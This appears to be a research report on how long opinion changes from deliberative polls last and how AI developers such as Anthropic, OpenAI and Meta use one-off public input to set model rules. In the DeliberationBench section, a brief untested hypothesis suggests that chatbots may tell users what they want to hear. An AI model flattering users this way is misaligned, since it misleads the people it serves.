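The simplest follow-up would ask every member to vote again on the same recommendations, with the same wording, about six months later. This would show whether the assembly would still pass them. It would not need a control group or a large sample, because the question is only about these members. Organizers would have to keep each member's original votes under a private code, since totals cannot show how many members switched sides. Nearly every member would also have to reply, because 5 missing votes out of 29 could decide whether a recommendation reached 80%.

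To find out whether the assembly changed attitudes permanently, organizers would also need a questionnaire before the first briefing and a control group. Volunteers who don't get a place would make good controls. In Belgium, 1,170 people signed up for 60 places, which left 1,110 who had also been willing to give up three weekends. Organizers chose members partly by age, education and similar traits, so they would need to compare each member with controls who had the same traits.

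A large control group partly makes up for a small assembly. If 57 Belgian members and 500 controls had answered a follow-up, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a remaining effect of about 0.34 points on the five-point scale. This assumes a standard deviation of 1 point and a correlation of 0.5 between first and later answers. If the panel caused the whole 1.2-point increase in trust, the follow-up could have detected the effect even after more than two-thirds of it had faded. With 29 members, as in Snohomish, the remaining effect would have to be about 0.46 points for the same chance of detection.

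Measuring the effect on people outside the assembly would take a separate experiment. Researchers could give one random group of residents the assembly's recommendations and reasons, a second group the same text without any mention of the assembly, and a third group nothing. The difference between the first two groups would show whether people respond to the assembly itself or only to its arguments. Detecting a 5-point difference between any two groups would take about 390 people in each. Detecting half that difference months later would take about 1,180 per group at follow-up, after adjusting for earlier answers and assuming the same correlation of 0.5 between earlier and later answers.

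## Do opinions formed in deliberation survive months later?

When deliberation changes people's opinions, much of the change disappears within a year. Follow-ups after three to six months have found more of the change intact, but the events and issues differ so much that the shorter interval may not be the reason. These studies covered subjects such as immigration, voting rules, unemployment and the euro. The follow-up surveys that touched on AI come from a 2024 poll of young American voters, and their published summaries contain no percentages.

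### Ten months after Dallas

America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll in Dallas, provides the most detailed evidence. Over a weekend, its 523 participants discussed five policy areas with experts and in fixed groups of about 13. They and 844 controls rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most sharply, where at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale.

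By the end of the weekend, the average Democrat and the average Republican had moved significantly closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals. Some changes reached 40 percentage points, among Republicans on the most hardline immigration proposals and among Democrats on the most ambitious redistribution plans. The control group's views hardly changed over the same period.

Fishkin and colleagues averaged each person's ratings into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table shows the participants' average scores. The last column is the shift that remained at T3, ten months later, divided by the shift at T2.

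| Issue area | T1 | T2 | T3 | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Health care was the only issue on which participants kept most of their shift, and that shift had been small. On the environment, they ended up slightly more conservative than they had started. Attrition cannot explain much of this, because 491 of the 523 participants answered the follow-up survey (T3). Participants' feelings about the other party, which had warmed over the weekend, also reverted.

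These shares do not subtract changes in the control group. Once Fishkin and colleagues subtracted those changes, the lasting effect on policy views appeared to "wash out". CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary of the article, describes the remaining differences as still significant compared with the control group, but the article does not support this.

On immigration, the participants gave up most of their shift to the left, but the effect probably also shrank because voters in the control group moved partway toward the participants' new position. The participants were still 0.33 points to the left of where they had started. If about 700 controls answered at T3 and their ratings varied as much as the participants' did, the comparison had a margin of error of about 0.15 points. For the difference to fall within that margin, the controls must have moved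 left by about 0.2 points.

The comparison also does not rule out a small lasting effect. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error across all 26 proposals was about 0.09 points, as large as the participants' remaining shift. Even if the control group's views had not changed at all, participants could have kept anywhere from none to about two-thirds of their initial shift.

### Did participants become more engaged citizens?

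Other effects of the weekend seemed to last. At T3, participants were more likely than controls to believe that they had political opinions "worth listening to", a belief that political scientists call internal efficacy. They also followed the 2020 presidential campaign more closely. More of them knew which parties controlled the House and the Senate, although this knowledge had not improved by the end of the weekend. Fishkin and colleagues infer that participants kept learning about politics on their own after they got home.

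The most striking difference between participants and controls was in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, a year after the event, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. The gap among controls was 4 points, close to the actual result.

Deliberation probably did not cause this whole difference. Fishkin and colleagues used the controls' data to build a model that predicted votes from people's characteristics and their opinions before the event. Its predictions were about right for most participants, but it underestimated support for Biden, mainly among those with policy scores between 3 and 5 and especially those without a college degree. If the model was right about everyone else, part of the gap between the groups probably existed before anyone deliberated. The groups' make-up stayed stable from survey to survey, which rules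 out uneven attrition as the main cause but does not rule out a difference that existed from the start.

The evidence on turnout is also weaker than it looks. About 91% of participants and 86% of controls named a major-party candidate they would vote for, which Fishkin and colleagues treat as intending to vote. About 5% of each group said they would not vote or would choose a third party, so the gap comes from people who did not know, declined to answer or skipped the question. They made up about 10% of controls and 4% of participants. Participants were therefore more likely to have made up their minds, but not necessarily more likely to vote. Fishkin and colleagues' analysis of how deliberation influenced voting gave essentially the same results for people whose official voting records they could confirm.

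They argue that the weekend made participants more attentive and confident, which later influenced whether and how they voted. They call this combined effect a "civic awakening". They estimate that the leftward shift in policy views during the weekend raised the probability of voting for Biden by about 2 percentage points, or 6 points among people in the middle of the policy scale. These estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both the shift and the vote. For example, someone already becoming disillusioned with Trump might have moved left in Dallas but voted for Biden even without the event.

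Participants' votes matched their policy views more closely than the controls' votes matched theirs. The difference between the groups was largest for views held at T3, after most of the reversion had occurred, though the differences between the estimates for T1, T2 and T3 could be due to chance. Participants may have become better at voting for what they believed without keeping the beliefs they had formed in Dallas, which would complicate the idea that they voted on their considered judgments.

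*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, by the same team (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues), reports a related effect from a poll on climate and energy. In September 2021, 962 Americans deliberated online, while 661 controls only answered the surveys. Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change. A year later, shortly before the 2022 midterm elections, deliberation still appeared to make climate more important to how people voted. The article's main results for that date concern voting, not whether participants still supported the policies.

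Which party people wanted to control Congress was more closely tied to their views on the importance of climate among participants than among controls, though participation had no strong effect of its own on that preference. Participants were 10% more likely than controls to want Democratic control among people who rated climate as most important to their vote, and 23% less likely among people who did not consider it important. The groups showed no such difference for ratings of the importance of crime and democracy, which the event had not covered, so a general difference in political interest is a less likely explanation. But people rated the importance of climate a year after the event, and deliberation may have changed who gave a high rating. Participants and controls who gave the same rating may therefore have been different kinds of people.

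### Three months after a debate on elections

Participants in another poll in the series, on voting and elections, kept more of the change in their policy views. Helena's *America in One Room* follow-up study on democratic reform covers more than 500 people who deliberated by video for a weekend or an equivalent time. Helena, a nonprofit that organizes the series with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, surveyed them and a control group again about three months later. The table gives the percentage of participants who took each position.

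| Position | T1 | T2 | T3 | Share of shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore felons' voting rights when they leave prison | 50 | 65 | 58 | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility | 49 | 72 | 59 | 43% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57 | 64 | 64 | 100% |
| Make each state's chief election official non-partisan | 49 | 54 | 54 | 100% |
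| Let voters rank candidates in congressional primaries | 44 | 53 | 49 | 56% |
| Keep electing representatives from single-member districts | 46 | 40 | 39 | 117% |

These figures may overstate how durable the changes were, because they again don't subtract changes in the control group. Subtracting a rise of just 3 points among the controls between T2 and T3 would cut retention on felons' voting rights from 53% to 33%.

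A bigger problem is that Helena lists only the proposals on which participants' change from T1 to T3 differed significantly from the controls'. Suppose support for each of 20 proposals rose by 10 points, then ten proposals lost the whole gain and ten kept 6 points. A list of only the ten that kept some of their gain would show 60% retention, when the average across all 20 was 30%. The study is therefore good evidence that some changes lasted three months, but it cannot show how much of the change lasted on a typical proposal.

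Participants' belief that their political opinions were worth listening to (internal efficacy) lasted better than most of their policy views. The share who held this belief rose from 65% to 75% and was still 74% three months later. This matches the pattern in the 2019 poll, although this summary does not give the control group's answers.

### Follow-ups in Hungary, Canada and Denmark

Few other follow-ups have compared participants with controls a year later. One followed a deliberative poll in Kaposvár, Hungary, where 108 residents spent a weekend in June 2008 discussing unemployment, the economy and European integration. *Temporary and Lasting Effects of a Deliberative Event* (Lengyel, Göncz and Vépy-Schlemmer, 2015) compared 90 of them with 96 people who had expressed interest in the event but had not come. Both groups answered a survey before the event and again in August 2009.

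Participants' answers changed significantly on about half of the 20 questions during the weekend, and many then changed back. The share who thought the government had a duty to provide jobs for everyone fell from 38% to 17%, then rose to 43% a year later. Support for paying benefits to everyone in need rose from 53% to 80%, then fell to 59%.

Lengyel and colleagues attribute lasting changes to deliberation on only two questions. The first was what share of taxes the European Union should redistribute. Participants raised their preferred share from 10% to 23% and still favored 19% a year later, while the controls moved only from 15% to 16%. The second was whether markets should be as open as possible. Participants became more favorable over the weekend and later returned roughly to their original view, while the controls turned against open markets. Deliberation may still have had a lasting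 effect, because without it the participants might have turned against open markets too.

Even these two effects are uncertain. The study counted results as significant at the 10% level, and testing 20 questions at that level would produce about two false positives on average. Over the whole year, which included the start of the financial crisis, participants' answers also moved no further from their starting points than the controls' answers did.

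The civic effects didn't last as well in Kaposvár as in the United States. Right after the weekend, three-quarters of participants said it had made them more motivated to take part in public debate. A year later, they credited the event significantly less with motivating them, and they placed more weight on being paid as a reason for attending.

A Canadian study found changes in opinion that lasted about six months. In late 2012, a citizens' panel in Edmonton spent 42 hours over six Saturdays discussing energy and climate policy and writing recommendations to the city council. For *Citizen Panels and Opinion Polls*, Boulianne, Loptson and Kahane (2018) surveyed the panelists before the event, on its last day and about six months later. On a four-point scale, support for promoting renewable energy fell from 3.69 before the event to 3.40 on the last day, and was 3.37 at follow-up. Support for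 promoting public transit, cycling and walking fell from 3.57 to 3.29 and then to 3.22. Views on three other policies did not change significantly.

Boulianne and colleagues suggest that the panel's length and the task of writing a report helped produce these changes. But they had no control group at the start and polled other residents only at the follow-up, so they could not separate the panel's effect from any general fall in support. The panelists had also started out more enthusiastic than the residents in that poll, and unusually high ratings tend to fall when people answer again. Only about 45 panelists answered each question.

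Shorter events on similar subjects have had mixed results. Boulianne and colleagues cite two one-day events. French and Laver (2009) found that opinions changed on all seven policies after an event on waste incineration in Ireland, but the changes had not lasted to the follow-up nine months later. Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011) found that support for conservation and efficiency fell during an event on energy and continued to fall afterward, from 4.2 before the event to 3.6 at the delayed follow-up.

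In 2000, 364 people in Denmark met to discuss whether the country should adopt the euro (Hansen and Normann Andersen, 2007, *How deliberation makes better citizens*). Support rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%, according to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants' opinions*. The share with neither opinion must have fallen from 18% to about 1%, so much of the change came from people making up their minds rather than from opponents becoming supporters. At least a fifth of participants changed their minds more than once.

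Participants still had their new knowledge three months later, but their opinions had "reverted somewhat", according to Danish researchers quoted by Lengyel and colleagues. The event took place a few weeks before the national referendum on the euro, according to Participedia, an online database of public participation, so participants had been through the end of a campaign and a vote by the time of the follow-up. Lasting knowledge and partly reverted opinions fit the theory that people can remember facts while their attitudes drift back.

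An average can also revert while individual opinions become more stable. In *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening*, a study of a later Danish poll, Jensen, Hansen and colleagues (2021) found that people's answers correlated more strongly between later surveys than between the first two. They interpret this as a sign that information and deliberation helped people form stable opinions. Some of the pattern could also come from repetition, since people may answer a question more consistently when they have answered it before.

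### Why did opinions revert in some places and not others?

The table compares the five events with results on whether policy attitudes lasted.

| Event | Issues | Time to follow-up | Political events in between | Did the changes last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America in One Room, 2019 | The most partisan national issues | 10 months | Presidential campaign, pandemic | No clear effect net of controls |
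| America in One Room: Democratic Reform | Voting and elections | 3 months | Continued partisan debate | Yes, in part, on the proposals listed |
| Kaposvár, 2008 | Jobs, economy, European integration | 14 months | Financial crisis | On 2 of 20 questions |
| Edmonton, 2012 | Energy and climate | 6 months | Little coverage of the panel's report | Yes, on 2 of 5 policies, without a full control group |
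| Denmark, 2000 | Adopting the euro | 3 months | National referendum | Partly |

The simplest explanation is that the changes fade with time, since the two longest follow-ups found the least lasting change. But policy attitudes were measured at only one follow-up per event. Later surveys of the 2019 participants covered voting and dropped the policy questions. These studies therefore can't show whether opinions slipped back steadily or had already reverted within a few weeks.

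Fishkin and colleagues blame the political environment. Their participants went home to "an extremely polarizing and nasty campaign" and to their usual friends and media. A campaign repeats competing messages for months, and these can cancel an effect. But a campaign cannot be the whole explanation. Participants in Kaposvár lost most of their changes without a presidential campaign, and the controls lived through the same financial crisis.

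Messages from their own party may also move people back toward their earlier opinions. A Republican who becomes more open to immigration over a weekend will hear Republican politicians argue against it all year. The 2019 results fit this account, but Fishkin and colleagues built their score only from proposals that already divided the parties. To test the explanation, they would have to check whether participants kept more of their changes on the other 21 proposals.

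The poll on elections provides a partial test of the party explanation, and the results do not favor it. If party loyalty were the main cause of reversion, Republicans should have lost more of their shift than other people did. Republican support for restoring felons' voting rights rose from 35% to 57% after deliberation and was 48% three months later, so 59% of the shift remained, compared with 53% for the whole sample. On online voter registration, however, Republican support rose from 30% to 48% and then fell to 38%, so 44% of the shift remained. The party explanation might still hold over a longer period, or for issues that politicians talk about more often.

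People's usual social networks explain the differences between the events somewhat better. Boulianne and colleagues point out that the Edmonton panelists had moved toward the opinions of other residents. Their friends and neighbors would therefore have reinforced their new doubts. In the 2019 poll, many participants had moved away from the views of their own party's supporters, so going home exposed them to people who disagreed with their new views. On this account, whether a change lasts should depend on whether it brings people's views closer to those of the people around them.

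None of these studies directly tested whether losing contact with fellow participants contributes to reversion, and the drift of unusually high ratings toward the average would produce the same result in Edmonton. Organizers could test this by randomly choosing some small groups to meet online every month after the event. Because the meetings would also refresh people's memories, a second set of groups should receive written reminders of the arguments instead. If members of the groups that met kept more of their changes than other participants, including those who received reminders, losing contact would be part of the reason for reversion.

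Some of the apparent reversion may also be a correction of exaggerated answers at T2. Danish researchers have suggested that deliberation can create a temporary bandwagon effect, in which people go along with a view popular in the room. If so, part of the change never reflected firm opinions, and its disappearance is weak evidence of how long such opinions last.

Kaposvár's questions on European integration may be a better guide to attitudes toward AI than American disputes over immigration. Lengyel and colleagues describe integration as a distant, abstract and complicated subject on which many people had no settled views. Participants changed their answers to nearly all of the six integration questions during the weekend, but only one question showed a lasting change that the researchers attributed to deliberation. If people treat AI policy the same way, a weekend of deliberation could easily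 produce large changes in their views, but those changes would be hard to sustain even without a partisan campaign. This is an inference from a small study of another issue.

### The follow-ups that touched on AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from America in One Room: The Youth Vote, which brought 430 first-time voters to Washington, D.C., in July 2024. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2024) reports that 250 young people served as controls and that AI was on the agenda with the economy and taxes. Support for federal action to prevent the sale or use of biased algorithms rose from 48.6% to 54.5%, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Historic America in One Room Deliberative Poll Releases Data* (2024).

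The poll also asked about using AI to moderate harmful content on social media. Fast and Liu's *Youth and Technology* reports that support for this ended at 39%, as participants worried about overreach, ineffective systems and bias, but does not give the starting figure. Support also fell for several other restrictions, including requiring parental consent for social media users under 16 (from 55% to 39%) and an annual test of teenagers' digital literacy and knowledge of privacy (from 42% to 35%).

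The organizers surveyed participants twice more, before and after the November 2024 election. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu describes "some persistent opinion changes", including greater awareness of the trade-offs in AI moderation and a continued preference for education over restrictions. But Siu's summary gives no percentages and mentions no comparison with the controls. Awareness of trade-offs is also closer to knowledge than to an attitude.

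Even with complete figures, the poll would be too small to settle whether the change in opinion on biased algorithms lasted. A follow-up that adjusted for earlier answers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 10 percentage points, assuming everyone answered again and their first and later answers correlated at 0.5. The immediate rise was only 5.9 points, before subtracting any change in the control group.

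A successor event may add some evidence. Close Up's *About NextGen Roundtable* announced a gathering of 400 first-time voters in July 2026, with a follow-up survey in the fall. It does not state whether AI was on the agenda or whether the organizers would survey a control group. Including AI and a control group would matter more for this question than another large sample.

### Most people do not notice that they have changed

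Helena's *America in One Room* page on the Youth Vote says that later surveys "confirmed the enduring impact of the experience" and that participants reported shifts in their attitudes. Such self-reports are weak evidence. In two Finnish mini-publics, Himmelroos and Christensen found that people who denied changing their position on nuclear power had still switched sides on an average of 1.8 of the eight questions, compared with 2.8 for those who said they had changed. On immigration, the averages were 1.9 and 3.1 of 14 questions.

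The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. In the first mini-public, 45% of participants agreed that their views on energy policy had changed, about twice the share who agreed that they had changed their position on nuclear power. People answering the broader question may have thought of things they had learned as well as opinions they had revised.

Himmelroos and Christensen expected some forms of deliberation to make people more aware of changes in their own opinions. At the nuclear power event, half the groups had to write a common statement while the others held a secret ballot. At the immigration event, some groups mixed supporters and opponents while others contained only people who broadly agreed. Neither difference clearly affected how well people recognized that their opinions had changed, although the groups were small enough that the researchers could have missed a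 modest effect.

One possible reason is that people dislike noticing contradictions in their own views, so they forget or play down what they used to think. People who believe they have always held their new opinion may keep it because they see nothing to reconsider. They could just as easily return to their old opinion, because they never consciously decided to change it. The Finnish study cannot distinguish these possibilities, since it compared only the surveys before and after deliberation.

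Organizers could test whether noticing and explaining a change of opinion helps to preserve it. At the end of the event, they would show a random half of participants their own T1 and T2 answers and ask them to explain any differences. If the exercise helps, this group should keep more of its changes at T3 than the other half. It might also prompt some people to withdraw answers they had given carelessly, so the organizers would need to record opinions again before everyone went home.

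## How do AI developers and governments use public input, and how stable is it?

AI developers usually ask the public once how a model should behave, then build the answers into written rules and product defaults that stay in use until staff change them. None of the exercises in the table has a published follow-up survey of the same people, so the companies can't tell how many would still give the same answers.

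| Exercise | People | What they did | Times surveyed | What organizers announced next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Wrote and voted on rules for a chatbot | Once | No second vote reported |
| Meta Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | Deliberated on chatbots | Before and after | Calls to tell participants the results |
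| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranked chatbot responses | Once | More work on public input |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Deliberated on AI agents | Before and after | Another forum in 2026 |
| Anthropic Public Record, 2025 | 51,993 Americans | Answered questions on hopes, fears and regulation | Once | Regular new surveys |

### From votes to a trained model

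The 2023 experiment is the clearest example of how public votes can be used to train a model. Anthropic trained its chatbot, Claude, partly on a written list of principles that the company calls a constitution. A model compares two possible responses to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. Its choices are then used as feedback for training. For the experiment, Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to replace the company's principles with the public's.

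*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers collected public input. They recruited adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, and screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, and participants had to cast 30 votes before adding any. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

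Polis then sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, with about two-thirds in the larger one. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' levels of support:

Score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

The formula favors statements that both groups support. A statement with 85% support in each group scores 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.72. A statement supported by everyone in the larger group but only 40% of the smaller group scores 0.40, even though about 80% of all participants agree with it.

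The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cutoff score at 0.723. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Anthropic (2023) published the final list of 75 principles. About half of the ideas overlapped with those in the company's own constitution.

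Finally, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on language and math tests, but the one with the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

The list would probably have been somewhat different if the researchers had repeated the vote. The cutoff was close to the median score of 0.70, so a small change in support could have moved a statement on or off the list. If participants spread their votes evenly across the statements, each statement received about 140 votes, and a score at the cutoff had a margin of error of about 0.1. Statements near the top, where the best score was 0.96, were much less likely to drop off. A general fall in agreement would not have changed the list, because the researchers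 chose statements by rank.

Anthropic took one idea from the experiment, accessibility for people with disabilities, and added it as a principle to the constitution for its Claude 3 models in 2024. But in January 2026, the company moved away from a simple list of principles and published a new constitution meant to teach Claude how to think, according to *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026). Staff can add or drop a principle on a list after a new vote, but it is less clear how they would use votes on short statements to revise a document that explains how to reason. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, argues that the new constitution leaves the decisions to Anthropic and that its thoroughness discourages public debate.

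Anthropic has since begun asking the public broader questions. In the first Anthropic Public Record survey, 71% of Americans wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, and 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about it (Anthropic, 2026). A second survey of the same size would have an 80% chance of detecting a national change of about 1.2 percentage points. Anthropic plans regular surveys but has not said that it will question the same people each time, which it would need to do to learn how many individuals changed their minds. Anthropic also promised in *Inviting hard questions* (2026) to report what it does in response to the public's questions about AI. Those reports could show what Anthropic changed because of public input, but not whether people still hold the views they expressed.

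### What OpenAI did with people's rankings

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started from its existing Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

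OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read people's preferences and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. In the other, a model drafted the changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. Staff then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. The staff considered risks that people judging one response at a time had little reason to think about, such as someone using a permissive rule for mass political manipulation.

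Participants ranked responses, and OpenAI drew rules from those rankings but acknowledges that it did not check the final proposals with them. Someone might prefer a blunt reply to one question about a conspiracy theory but oppose a rule requiring blunt replies to all such questions. A follow-up would therefore have to check both whether participants still ranked the responses the same way and whether they supported the resulting rules. OpenAI also lists as a limitation that its methods do not yet capture how principles shift over time.

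*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) lists collective alignment among the public feedback mechanisms the company is investing in. OpenAI had earlier run pilot studies with around 1,000 people. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. They usually write it to describe behavior no more than three months ahead of current models. Frequent revision makes it easier to drop a rule that people no longer support, but unless staff ask the public first, they may also drop one that people still support.

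### Chatbot features and a county council

Meta gives the most detailed account of what a company changed after a deliberative poll. In *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*, Meta credits the forum with guiding how it notifies users about AI features, what its chatbots remember, and its choice of a more neutral default style for AI agents. The evidence is probably best for memory, where opinions shifted in the same direction in all four countries. Meta does not explain what it would have done without the forum, so it is hard to tell how much the results influenced its decisions.

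Meta also expects the results to provide "lasting direction" because the forum dealt with basic values instead of particular products. This is plausible, since a preference for being informed could last longer than any one chatbot. But the forum measured those values through ratings of specific proposals, and Meta could test its expectation only by collecting the ratings again.

The most specific product change followed an earlier forum, on bullying and harassment in virtual worlds. Meta reports that this forum contributed directly to the addition of "mute assist", a form of automatic speech detection for public worlds.

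The organizers of the Industry-Wide Forum hope for "durable steers", but the companies have said more about its findings than about any changes they made in response. Meta's account lists what participants wanted from AI agents but doesn't name any product that Meta changed as a result. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab quotes Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, as saying that the results underscore the importance of the company's existing focus on security, privacy and safeguards, but this doesn't show whether Cohere changed anything.

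In *Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, the Stanford lab promised calls with participants from every Meta forum since 2022 to explain the findings and Meta's response. The announcement does not mention a survey. Adding one would add little expense, but the lab would need to send it before the call, because people who hear that a company followed their advice may become more attached to that advice.

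Governments have used deliberation on AI mainly as advice. The Snohomish County Council recognized its assembly's work, but that does not commit the council to adopting the recommendations. The poll on Colorado's AI law took place after the legislature had passed the law, so the results could inform only later amendments. Deliberation has a weaker link to federal policy. The Hoover Institution reports that two members of Congress were among fifty people at a symposium on public attitudes toward AI in December 2025, but their attendance is not evidence that they used the results in legislation.

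### Would people make the same choice again?

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether people's moral choices about who should receive a donated kidney stay the same over time. The researchers picked this subject partly because hospitals could use AI trained on such choices to help allocate organs. They asked participants to choose between pairs of imaginary patients like these two.

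| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work a week after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

About 53% of the answers favored patient A. In the larger of two studies, 52 people made 60 choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognize. On the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the three that divided the group, including the pair above, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent.

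People probably changed their choices because they were torn between the two patients, as Zaller's account of mixed considerations would predict. Carelessness does not seem to be the main reason, since for the pair in the table, people took an average of 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They were also less consistent when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally.

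A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), found similar instability. It analyzed 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions within two weeks. On average, participants departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks completed fewer than three sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

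Keswani and colleagues also trained a simple model on each person's choices in each session. Two models of the same person agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random answers would have lowered agreement equally at every interval, so some people had changed how they decided. Some considered fewer factors in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered to them or were tired of the kidney-patient cases.

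*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes collecting people's preferences repeatedly over time to separate deeply held views from passing ones. If someone makes their usual choice 87% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers will match that choice about 95% of the time. Taking the majority reduces the effect of random variation, but if the person has changed their mind, it may reflect a view they no longer hold.

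Vote totals can be more stable than individual answers, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. Boerstler and colleagues measured only how consistent individuals were. The constitution experiment also selected statements with broad support, and answers to these may be more stable. People were most consistent about the kidney choices on which nearly everyone agreed. But the comparison is loose, because people may agree with a vague statement such as "AI should be respectful" without having thought about it.

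The control group in Meta's 2023 forum allows a similar test of preferences about AI. Its members rated each proposal twice, and by the earlier estimate, the typical correlation between the two ratings was a little under 0.5. If ratings follow a bell curve, about a third of people would move between the upper and lower half from one survey to the next. In the larger kidney study, two answers by the same person to the same divisive pair differed only about a fifth of the time. Preferences about chatbots may therefore be less settled than these moral choices, although the two studies used different scales and intervals.

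Inconsistency may also explain some of the disagreement that OpenAI found. If people rank chatbot responses about as consistently as they choose between patients on the divisive pairs, even a model that correctly predicted everyone's usual preference would disagree with about 13% of their answers. OpenAI measured about 20% disagreement, so more than half of it could be noise rather than objections to the Model Spec. Noise matters less where many participants disagreed in the same direction, and OpenAI focused on preferences that people shared. Asking each participant to rank a few of the same responses again a month later would give a better estimate of the noise.

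### A benchmark made from opinion shifts

A deliberative poll's results can also stay in use as a standard for judging chatbots. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) treats deliberative polling as an example of acceptable influence, so that good influence can be told from bad without first agreeing on which opinions are right. If talking to a chatbot shifts people's opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, the paper counts this as a sign, though not proof, that the chatbot's influence is desirable.

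Researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Thirty-six came from Meta's forum and concerned chatbots, and the rest concerned voting, climate and energy, taxes and benefits. The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six AI models and rated the proposals again. The models were not told to persuade anyone. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their assigned topic with the model, and the others discussed travel, so that the researchers could separate the effect of the discussion from that of using a chatbot.

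Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the conversations. The association was statistically significant for both the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01) and the others (p = 0.02), but people who had talked about travel showed no such pattern. If each proposal counted as an independent observation, these p-values would correspond to moderate correlations of about 0.4. Random error in both sets of shifts probably makes the similarity look weaker than it is.

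The deliberative polls had narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbot conversations left it almost unchanged (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do, but they did not test this.

The nine proposals on taxes and benefits come from America in One Room, where most of the shift in economic views had disappeared ten months later. If the other shifts fade too, the benchmark compares a chatbot with people's first reaction to information and argument, which may differ from their lasting opinion. The researchers measured chatbot users' opinions only before and right after the conversation, so nobody knows whether those changes fade at the same rate.

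However, if every shift faded by the same proportion, the correlation across proposals would not change, and neither would the benchmark's results. Uneven fading could change them, but the earlier figures from America in One Room suggest that much of the pattern of shifts lasted. Across its five issue areas, participants' shifts right after the event have a correlation of about 0.8 with the shifts that remained ten months later. This figure is based on very few areas, and it is probably too high because both shifts are measured from the same first survey and neither subtracts the control group's change.

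The reason opinions revert also matters. If participants return to their old views because they forget the arguments or hear a one-sided campaign, their opinions right after the poll may still be a good guide to what informed people think. But if they changed their views only to go along with the group, the benchmark would reward chatbots for imitating social pressure. The similarity between the two sets of shifts is some evidence against this, because people who talk to a chatbot have no group to go along with, though they may still want to show the researchers that they learned something.

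Hewitt and colleagues defend the benchmark by pointing to the process. People who disagree about taxes can still accept that balanced information and discussion with opponents are a fair way to change someone's mind. Participants also learn about the subject and, if they change their views, do so mainly for reasons they accept. This defense does not require the changes to be permanent.

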